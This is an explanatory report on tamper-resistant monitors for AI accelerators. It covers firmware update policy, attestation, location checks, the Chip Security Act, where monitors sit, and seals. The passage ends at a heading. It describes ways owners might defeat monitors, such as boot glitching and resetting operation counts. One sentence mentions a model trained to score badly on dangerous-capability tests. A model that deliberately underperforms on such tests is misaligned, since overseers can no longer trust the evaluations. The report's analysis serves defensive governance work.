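# Tamper-resistant hardware for monitoring AI compute: whether its firmware should be updatable, and what each choice costs in security

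## What the hardware is for, and why updating it is a problem

An AI accelerator is a chip whose circuits suit the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. The largest models need many thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies design the best ones. Governments that want to know who is training powerful AI, or to keep certain groups from getting it, have therefore taken an interest in the chips. One idea is to give each accelerator a monitor that reports where the chip is and what it computes. In some versions, the monitor can also stop the chip when its use breaks a rule. The chip's owner may want to interfere with the monitor, so it has to resist tampering.

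The monitor runs on firmware, the low-level code inside a device that controls its hardware. Some firmware bugs let an attacker defeat the monitor, so its designers will want a way to fix them after the chip has left the factory. But anyone who can install a fix can also install a version that reports nothing, or one that reports much more than the owner agreed to. Much of the design work goes into allowing fixes without also allowing these other changes.

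### One chip, from power-on to a signed report

The hardware relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. A digital signature shows who approved a file. The manufacturer computes the signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

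When an accelerator in a server rack powers on, a small processor inside it first runs the boot ROM, which is code built into the silicon at the factory that nobody can change afterwards. The boot ROM reads the next piece of firmware from storage and checks its signature against the manufacturer's public key. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way; otherwise, start-up halts. This process is called secure boot. It depends on the boot ROM, the stored public key and the circuits that do the checking, because nothing earlier exists to check them. Together they form the root of trust, the small part of the chip that every later check assumes is working correctly.

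As each piece loads, the chip also records its fingerprint, usually by folding it into a running total:

new total = H(old total, H(firmware))

where H is the hash function. The total at the end depends on every piece of firmware and on the order in which they loaded, and later code cannot wind it back to an earlier value.

To request a report, an outside party called the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. A secure element, which is a hardened chip or block that stores keys and runs a small amount of security code, uses a private key that should never leave it to sign the random number, the running total and the contents of the report together. The result is an attestation, a signed statement by the device of its identity and of the firmware it is running. The random number shows that the statement is not a copy of an earlier one. The verifier checks the signature, then compares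 the running total with a reference measurement, the published fingerprint of an approved firmware version.

None of this shows that the firmware is secure. A signature proves where the code came from, and an attestation proves which code is running. If the approved version has a vulnerability, secure boot will still load it and the attestation will still match.

AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Google uses such features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS warns that designers of commercial versions do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which is the kind of attacker an export-control monitor would face.

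### What the chip could report

The chip's identity is the easiest thing to report because the attestation already includes it. A verifier with a list of chips and their keys can tell whether the accelerator now responding is the one the manufacturer sold to a particular buyer.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. If a buyer in Kuala Lumpur had moved the chip to Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, its reply to a Kuala Lumpur landmark would take at least about 17 milliseconds. The owner can make the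 chip look further away by adding delay, but cannot shorten the time the signal needs to travel. The method gives a maximum distance, not an exact position, and does not access the data on the chip. It also depends on nobody copying the signing key, because a machine near the landmark with a copy could answer on time while the chip worked elsewhere.

The amount and kind of computation are much harder to report, because the monitor has to see the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor, an auxiliary processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read all the information and instructions passing either way. Guarantee processors on many chips would combine their records and sign a summary. The summary could state, for example, that a given model took fewer than some number of arithmetic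 operations to train, without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The paper also discusses reports on how a developer trained a model and how the model scored in automated tests of dangerous capabilities. It acknowledges that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on such tests, and that detecting this is a very difficult open problem.

The need for updates grows along this scale. Answering a timed signal takes little code, and the check relies on the speed of light, which doesn't change. Code that classifies AI workloads is large, so it will have more flaws, and it will go out of date as training methods change, even if nobody attacks it.

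### Reporting on a chip and stopping it

CNAS distinguishes verification from enforcement. Verification lets another party check a user's claim about what a chip is doing, while enforcement prevents prohibited uses. CNAS's main proposal for enforcement is the operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission to use the chip. If the manufacturer or a regulator does not renew the licence, the chip stops or slows down. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as an optional addition to verification, useful when punishment after the fact does not work, as with a terrorist group that is indifferent to it or a state strong enough to resist it.

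Verification and enforcement need different update policies, because mistakes in them cost different amounts. Suppose the firmware of a monitor that only reports falls out of date. The verifier sees the old version in the attestation, gives the report less weight and perhaps sends an inspector. The owner's training run carries on. A botched update is survivable too, since the worst it does to the owner's work is to leave a gap in the evidence. Owners could reasonably install updates at their own pace, knowing that their reports lose credibility while they wait. (A malicious update is worse, because it could leak what the chip is computing.)

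An enforcing monitor leaves less room for error. An old version with a known vulnerability may let a forbidden job run without alerting anyone, which is a strong reason to make updates compulsory. Yet a faulty update can halt a data centre, and a malicious one could simultaneously halt every data centre that uses the chip. Enforcement therefore calls for both faster patching and stricter control over who may issue a patch, and these two requirements are in tension.

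Compulsory updating is also a form of enforcement. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. CNAS wants a security module that forces users to move to the patched version when someone finds a vulnerability. Either arrangement builds in an off switch, even on a chip whose monitor otherwise only reports. A government that promises its trading partners verification without enforcement has to give up forced patching and accept that some chips will run old firmware.

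### A flaw in 100,000 chips

Suppose 100,000 accelerators in data centres abroad each have a monitor that signs location reports. That number is realistic, since Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more GPUs than that, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A security researcher then discovers that the monitor will sign a false location under certain conditions. Perhaps only 200 of the chips belong to anyone who would exploit the flaw. The verifier can't identify those 200, because all 100,000 run the same approved firmware and their signatures are equally valid, so every report from the fleet becomes less trustworthy.

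If nobody can change the firmware, a flaw in it lasts as long as the hardware. The verifier can fall back on inspections, or the manufacturer can replace the hardware. At 500 chips a day, a crew would need 200 working days to replace 100,000 chips, and the owners of the buildings may not want them there. But a monitor that cannot be updated has no update key for a thief to steal or a government to demand. A wary foreign buyer can also have experts examine the firmware once and know that the chip will still be running the same version five years later. The case for fixed firmware is strongest for very small pieces of code, such as the boot ROM, where engineers have some hope of finding every mistake before manufacture.

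There is no obvious advocate for a monitor with no updatable parts. CNAS and Petrie and colleagues all want theirs to be updatable. Nvidia came closest to supporting a fixed design in August 2025, when it argued that backdoors and kill switches in chips "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia was objecting to remote control of chips, but part of that objection also applies to any update key. It did not propose chips without updates, and it regularly patches its own.

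If the manufacturer can change the firmware, the example ends much sooner. The manufacturer has the source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the key that secure boot checks against, so it could have a fix ready in days or weeks. Once a chip has installed the fix, its attestation shows the new version, so the verifier can tell which chips' reports to trust again. The industry already maintains accelerators this way, and the CNAS design stays close to that practice. CNAS also hopes that changes in export rules could reach chips as software updates. This may alarm a foreign owner, because one company's key controls all 100,000 monitors and that company answers to one government.

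Under the third design, the monitor accepts new firmware only when several designated parties, called approvers, have signed it. Petrie and colleagues give the widest account of this design. In their scheme, the power to set and change the rules could rest with anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. The design appeals most to rivals, who might each accept a monitor that neither can alter without the other. If a device has *n* approvers and needs signatures from *k* of them, an attacker must obtain *k* keys to install malicious firmware, while *n* − *k* + 1 approvers can block a repair by refusing to sign. With three signatures required out of five, both numbers are three. With five out of five, an attacker needs every key, but a single government can keep a flaw open. Even willing approvers need time to read a patch before they sign it, and all 100,000 monitors remain untrustworthy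 until they do.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip monitoring by law. The bill, the Chip Security Act, is a response to smuggling. Transformer reports that a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Financial Times traced about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China within three months. Republican Senator Tom Cotton leads the bill in the Senate. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

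On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the approval as part of "winning the AI Arms Race". By November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described a bipartisan push to keep it there, which the Trump administration had not endorsed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the Act to the final defence package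 on 3 December. As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law. Congress still has to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

The original bill was blunt. The text that the U.S. Congress published in May 2025 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered on 28 June is slower and looser. Eastland's sources describe only minimal changes to the Act in the final negotiations, but the negotiated text is not yet public, so the June version is a guide and no more than that. Its main terms are these:

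- The Commerce Department studies possible mechanisms and reports to Congress within 210 days of enactment.
- Within a year it requires every covered data-centre chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it. Chips inside the United States are exempt.
- The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security. On-site audits would count, as would sworn inventories by a reliable company or timed signals to a landmark server.
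- The department may make companies report chips whose location they cannot confirm, after a reasonable time to "verify or repair" the mechanism. In March the bill's supporters at FDD Action, in its *Action Alert* (2026), were still describing mandatory reporting of suspected diversion.
- Two years after enactment, and then annually for three more years, the department reviews whether to require stronger mechanisms. The review has to cover the risk that a mechanism introduces new vulnerabilities, and what it would cost to defeat one at scale.

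The Act falls on the verification side. The June text does not direct the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as kill switches or geofencing (blocking a chip outside a permitted area). It also does not direct the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. If chipmakers cannot be required to change the silicon, on-chip location checks will mostly arrive as new firmware or software for existing designs, and the yearly reviews could call for further versions. The Act therefore practically assumes that monitors can be updated, but it has no rule about who may sign or approve the updates, so by default the manufacturer will.

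Chipmakers dispute that this can be done. Their American trade association, the SIA (2026), said in March that it could not support blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and warned that rushing them into law would damage global trust in American chips. Some of the practical worries are fair. For instance, some data centres have no internet connection, so a chip there cannot answer a landmark server. From outside the industry, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* (2025) made the more pointed criticism that the draft at the time did not say how anyone would verify location once an attacker had compromised a chip's trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

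The sponsors answer that the technology exists. When the bill was new, Reuters reported that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips across its data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and to Nvidia's own statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". It also complains that the industry opposes deployment until the method has been validated at global scale, which would itself require deployment. Bill Foster, the leading Democratic co-sponsor in the House, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that of course they could do it. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Infobae, which relayed the interview. The cost looks small, since researchers at the Institute for AI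 Policy and Strategy, cited by Transformer, put the firmware update at under $1 million and the landmarks at 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

The sponsors have the stronger case on feasibility. A GPU can sign a reply and a server can time it, which is hard to call infeasible after a demonstration on real H100s. But that demonstration had a cooperative owner, so it is little evidence of security against a smuggler with the chip on a workbench and months to spare. The industry is right to call that "untested". The first monitors will probably work but have security flaws, so the unwritten rules about repair matter more than the dispute over feasibility suggests.

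The Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would go further, requiring every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. A flaw in that system, or a bad update to it, could stop chips from working.

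## Choosing where the monitor sits

How easily anyone can repair or remove a monitor depends on where it sits. The quickest option is software that runs beside the accelerator. New firmware could turn processors already inside the chip into a monitor. A data centre could swap a network card or management module for one that contains a monitor, or a manufacturer could add a separate guarantee processor. The slowest option is to build the monitor into the accelerator's silicon. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares most of these positions. It is part of flexHEG, the project in which Petrie and colleagues proposed the guarantee processor.

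### Software in a trusted execution environment

Nvidia's recent GPUs and many of the CPUs that manage accelerators have a trusted execution environment. Monitoring software can run inside it, and the hardware can attest to which software is running. Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using this to record how a developer trained a model. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, along with a temporary key for that session. The temporary key then signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures to see whether the developer used the declared code and data.

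Such software can record a job in great detail, but only if the developer chooses to run the job under it. The same GPU could run another job an hour later with no monitor. The records can prove what a chip did but not that it did nothing else, and the software can't block a forbidden job.

Scale is another obstacle, though a smaller one than before. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version of this protection covered only a single server. Its newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, extends the protection across the whole rack, according to Nvidia's *Vera Rubin Platform*, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting the protection. But a large training run still spans many racks (almost 1,400 for 100,000 GPUs), and somebody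 has to combine the records from all of them.

An owner with physical access is a serious problem for this kind of monitor. Nvidia did not claim that the 2025 version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have also broken trusted execution environments without opening the hardware, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats the repeated vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX as a warning. But software is the easiest kind of monitor to change. Its developer can publish a new version at any time, and the attestation shows who is running it. Outside companies can write the monitor using features that chipmakers already sell. Petrie and Aarne think this limited security may be enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide from its own government a major effort to defeat the monitor.

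### New firmware on processors already in the chip

An Nvidia GPU reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores alongside its main arithmetic units. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Firmware there could read the chip's state directly, and the owner would struggle to alter signals that never leave the silicon. The chip also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data traffic. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point for a monitor, but also the weakest against a determined adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging.

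Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a deliberately simple version. The firmware counts clock cycles and halts the chip once it has used up the allowance in its operating licence. Petrie expects this to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its GPUs in 2021, because the firmware does not try to identify what the chip is computing. A proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six. In the best case, chips already in data centres could have the firmware within a year.

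The design needs secure boot, rollback protection and some memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100, its leading data-centre GPU of 2022, has all three. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits of the protected memory are free. A firmware update can't add more, because it can only use the security hardware already on the chip.

Secure boot prevents an outside group from installing this kind of monitor without the manufacturer's signature. Outsiders would also find it hard to check that firmware on a proprietary chip does what the manufacturer claims.

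An owner with the right equipment can sometimes disturb a chip during start-up so that it accepts firmware it should reject. Petrie responds that such attacks may need expensive tools and may not work reliably on thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for export controls, since a smuggler gains little by unlocking a dozen GPUs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly says that firmware measures should reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but should not be expected to provide perfect security. The argument is much weaker for a treaty between rival states, because a state could afford the tools and would have years to refine the attack.

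### A replaced network card or management module

A monitor can do without the chipmaker's signature if it sits in a part that somebody else can supply. The most promising candidate is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the cluster. Modern cards have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and handle up to 800 gigabits per second. Amazon is already fitting its own cards to its Nvidia racks, so replacing the chipmaker's card is practical.

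The card's position is useful because accelerators must communicate constantly to train a large model. Their traffic shows which of them are working together and how data moves through the job, whereas observing a single accelerator shows only matrix multiplication.

However, the card handles only part of the traffic. GPUs that sit close together exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's faster private connection, which bypasses the card. On an H100, NVLink carries up to 900 gigabytes per second, while the link towards the wider network carries 128. To monitor the rest, the card would have to read the accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those reads, because they pass through several other components. When they wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing, the feature that protects monitoring software, also blocked other companies' devices from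 accessing memory, so it can hinder monitors that run on those devices.

The management module, a small plug-in board that controls a server's power and start-up, is a less ambitious choice. Many data centres use a standard form called DC-SCM. The module already has access to power readings, and replacing it barely affects performance. But the accelerator's data does not flow through it, so an owner could more easily feed it false information.

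Both parts have firmware that can be changed, and if a flaw is in the hardware, the operator can remove the card and keep the accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for this separation. Monitors inside an AI chip have the best access to its computations, but manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production. The paper calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Improving the security of a built-in monitor can also delay the whole accelerator, which no chip company wants. A separate device can be developed on its own schedule, and rival states can examine its design together without asking Nvidia to publish its GPU designs.

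The drawback is that if operators can remove the monitor for repair, its owner can also remove it to tamper with it or avoid monitoring, so seals and enclosures matter a great deal. Data-centre operators also have to agree to the swap, and the largest cloud companies have their own network hardware and security systems, which would be costly to replace. Some of the technology is still missing too. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems, including cryptographic commitments on the network data path, which would fix a record of the traffic without revealing its contents.

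### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The full flexHEG design puts an accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor only does monitoring, so it can be smaller and simpler than a GPU, and its designers can publish the plans without revealing an accelerator company's secrets. But Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, so that it can check random samples of the results. It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and enough storage for months of logs.

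A processor beside the accelerator can miss data that enters or leaves by another route. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor can inspect or stop them at the interlock, which could be part of the chip, part of its memory or a separate relay. In their preferred near-term version, a modified network card acts as the interlock for the traffic that passes through it.

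The interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so the monitor's designers don't have to trust the accelerator's internal circuits or know much about them. This makes it easier to move the monitor to a new model of chip, which matters because AI developers use many different chips and network layouts (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

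Petrie and Aarne show how interlocks could count the operations behind a model that thousands of accelerators trained together:

1. Each accelerator restarts to clear its memory, and its interlock sets its own count to zero.
2. As the accelerator works, its interlock keeps a running count of the operations. It also keeps a log of the counts it has received from other accelerators.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches the whole log.
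4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. For those already there, it keeps the higher count.

The log lists every accelerator separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the log kept only a single total, B would report 3,000 operations and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. With separate entries, A has 2,000 and B has 1,000, for a correct total of 3,000. The log for a million accelerators is roughly 30 megabytes, small enough for this to work at scale.

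A developer could still try to disguise a half-trained model as ordinary outside data and restart the operation count from zero. To slow this down, the interlock could delay large amounts of unexplained data for, say, three months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer would then need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁷ by restarting.

### What the interlock costs

Data that leaves the enclosure travels over cables that the owner controls, so the interlock has to encrypt it and check that nobody has altered it. The standard method, called AES-GCM, takes about 50 operations per byte for encryption and about half as many again for the check, or 75 in total. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second. The cost of protecting all its NVLink traffic is therefore

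(900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. The same sum gives about 0.5% for the slower link towards the wider network and 11% for all traffic between the chip and its memory. It makes sense, then, to draw the protected boundary around the memory as well as the chip, because the heaviest traffic then never needs encrypting.

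These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and circuits built for encryption would do the work more efficiently than general-purpose ones. Nvidia's Vera Rubin encrypts every connection in the rack, including NVLink, which also suggests that the overhead is acceptable. But Nvidia's encryption is not an interlock, because the guarantee processor can determine which accelerators are communicating only if it controls how they exchange their encryption keys.

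Speed is likely to cause more trouble. Nvidia lists the Rubin generation's NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second, four times the H100's. Protecting that much traffic would take 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 14% of an H100's computing capacity. An interlock designed for one generation could be too slow for the next, and no firmware update can make its circuits four times faster. Ansari notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much such an interlock would slow an accelerator.

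The guarantee processor's own logic remains easy to change because it is firmware. A version that fits existing servers needs the cooperation of data-centre operators and possibly server manufacturers. A version on the accelerator's circuit board or chip also needs the accelerator company's cooperation.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Petrie and colleagues suggest basing the most sensitive part of a guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two existing open-source designs for a root of trust. Anyone can read either design, which is unusual for chips and valuable to a buyer who suspects a backdoor.

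OpenTitan is a complete small chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton makes the first version. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip was on sale inside Chromebooks and was expected to be used in Google's data centres later in the year. More than 40,000 automated tests run on the design every night.

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that companies can build into their own CPUs, GPUs and storage drives. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded it in 2022, and they settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). The complete version has 1,640,145 logic gates, according to Microsoft's Bryankel in *Caliptra 2.1* (2025). At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, less than 0.01% of the number in an H100, so chip space is not a reason to leave out a good root of trust such as Caliptra.

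Both designs need changes before they can support a monitor that resists tampering by its owner. Google advertises an OpenTitan feature called ownership transfer, which puts buyers "in full control" of their own update schedule. Data centre operators want that control over a chip that protects their servers, but in a compute monitor it would let the owner decide which firmware counts as approved. Both designs can check and attest to firmware, but neither includes the much larger body of code needed to interpret an AI workload.

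OpenTitan also shows how repairs to silicon work in practice. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes testing the chip against attackers with physical access and strong laboratory equipment. The work led to several hardening measures that, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, benefit "future tape-outs", meaning later versions sent to the factory. Improvements that change the circuits can't be applied to the chips already in Chromebooks.

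### Thousands of small blocks in the silicon

A single guarantee processor gives attackers one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the accelerator. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as a switch that sends data left or right.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuits and, if the licence is valid, increases its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's calculations go wrong.

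The blocks take up very little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows fewer than 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the working circuits beside them. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie relies on numbers instead: the attacker needs thousands of precise alterations per chip, at a scale finer than most editing tools can manage, and has to repeat them on every chip.

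The blocks count operations and check permission, but they cannot detect whether the chip is training a model or forecasting the weather. Petrie suggests that later versions could approve particular workloads or keep a log. Fixed logic is plausible in the present design because the authoriser makes all the judgements, so a government can change its policy on who gets a licence without changing anything on the chip.

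Like any monitor that cannot be updated, one with its logic fixed in silicon has no update key to steal, and a single thorough examination of it stays valid. Inspectors could examine it by cutting open a sample of chips and comparing the circuits with the published design. The blocks also hold only a public key, so an attacker who scans one finds no secret.

But the public key is as permanent as everything else. Anyone who steals the matching private key can license every chip that trusts it, and the manufacturer can't replace the key on chips it has already sold. If somebody destroys all copies of the private key, the chips stop working for good. Petrie recommends secure backups, signatures from several parties and different keys for different batches of chips. These measures limit the damage, but the keys still can't be changed.

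Petrie's main protection against design flaws is variety. A chip could mix blocks that use different signature methods, blocks that don't need random numbers, and blocks that use no cryptography. An attacker who finds a weakness in one kind would still have to defeat the others.

Using several different kinds of block helps make up for the lack of updates by making it harder for an attacker to get in, but it also makes it more likely that a flaw will lock the owner out. Suppose a chip uses four kinds of block, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a given type of flaw. An attacker who must get past all four needs a flaw in every one, and the chance of that is about 1 in 160,000. But the chip fails if any one kind wrongly refuses valid licences, and the chance of at least one such flaw is about 19%. Without updates, that failure is permanent. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could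 block legitimate use and expects the chip industry's normal testing to catch them, which may be right for simple circuits.

The accelerator's designer has to be involved early. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for protecting advanced AI from hostile states, tells buyers to raise such features during the design phase, because chip companies have to include them before tape-out, when the finished design goes to manufacturing.

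### How long each would take

Built-in hardware has to get into new accelerators, which then have to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the first step would take one to four years from when manufacturers begin serious work. For the second, they use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, older chips quickly become a small share of the total. They estimate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Together, the two steps would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

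The second range follows from the growth rate. After 2.7 years of doubling every ten months, the total is more than nine times as large, so the chips that existed at the start make up about a tenth of it. After 3.9 years they make up about 4%. If growth slows, these older chips stay useful for longer. A group with modest needs could also go on using unmonitored chips well after frontier developers have moved to newer ones. Ansari cites a similar estimate from CNAS of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread.

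Retrofitting could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could deploy a full monitor in two to four years, through new firmware or replacement parts, if the monitor fits easily into existing data centres. This is longer than the one year Petrie estimates for a licence check, because a full monitor also has to interpret workloads.

| Where the monitor sits | Time to deploy | To fix a flaw in its code | To fix a flaw in its hardware |
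|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a trusted execution environment | Available now | Publish a new version | Replace the CPU or GPU |
| Firmware on existing processors | About 1 year for a licence check, 2–4 years for a full monitor | Manufacturer signs an update | Replace the accelerator |
| Network card or management module | 2–4 years | Install signed firmware | Swap the card or module |
| Guarantee processor built into the accelerator | 3.7–7.9 years | Install firmware with the agreed approvals | Replace the accelerator |
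| Security blocks in the silicon | 3.7–7.9 years | No code to update | Replace the accelerator |

These projects are already behind schedule. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) aimed for "guaranteeable chips" by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as a research problem, citing a lack of working prototypes. If manufacturers began today, chips with built-in monitors would replace older ones at the frontier between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

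A government that wants monitoring before 2030 will therefore have to rely on software, firmware or replacement parts. All of these can change after installation, so the question of who controls the changes will arise years before fixed silicon is available. Petrie suggests using the same licence format for the firmware version and its hardware successor, so that regulators can keep their approval system when the better chips arrive.

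## Sealing the hardware against physical tampering

A monitor's owner can usually reach it with tools, wherever it sits. The seal needs to be strong enough for the kind of attacker that owner might be. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale of attackers from *Secure, Governable Chips*. At the low end, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. Covert attackers spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. Open attackers spend heavily and don't care who finds out.

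### Companies, smugglers and states

A company that wants to evade domestic rules has to do it secretly. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knows could become a whistleblower. However, dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. If inspectors visit at random, the company can only tamper in ways that are hard to spot, or with a few chips that it can plausibly report as lost.

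Seals on chips don't help if a smuggler has to pass only one inspection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. The inspectors would have found any seals intact, because nobody needed to break them until the chips were out of the inspectors' reach.

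A state can use specialist laboratories to attack the monitor. If it claims to be complying with a treaty, it might have hundreds of experts working on this in secret. It might also help design the monitor and add a hidden weakness, such as an enclosure that one kind of laser can defeat. A state that has openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands of experts and apply any successful method to all its chips.

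The attacker's aim also matters. Stealing a trained model may require opening only one device, whereas escaping an operating licence means defeating thousands.

### When tamper evidence is enough

An attack on tamper-evident hardware leaves a trace that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but the hardware doesn't stop the attack. Tamper-responsive hardware detects an attack and reacts by erasing its keys or disabling the chip.

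Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification. The owner of a monitor that only reports gains nothing by attacking it openly, because the verifier would stop believing its reports. The owner has to cheat in secret, so the risk of leaving a trace is a deterrent.

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. Suppose an owner tampers with 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they always recognise tampering when they see it, the chance that they miss all of the altered chips is about

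0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If the owner alters only ten chips, the same inspection has about a 3% chance of finding one, but ten chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They estimate that this would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could be ready to deploy in one to three years. Some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, though it would be difficult to do this secretly across a large fraction of a data centre. Maintenance is another weak point, because a technician who opens a server for a legitimate repair could also alter it.

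The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that depends on guards, access controls and inspections, and never uses seals or hardware keys as the only defence.

Tamper evidence is of little use on chips that inspectors can't reach, and it doesn't deter a state willing to break a treaty openly. If the monitor has to enforce a rule in these cases, the enclosure must disable the chip before the attacker can disable the monitor.

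### How an enclosure detects an attack

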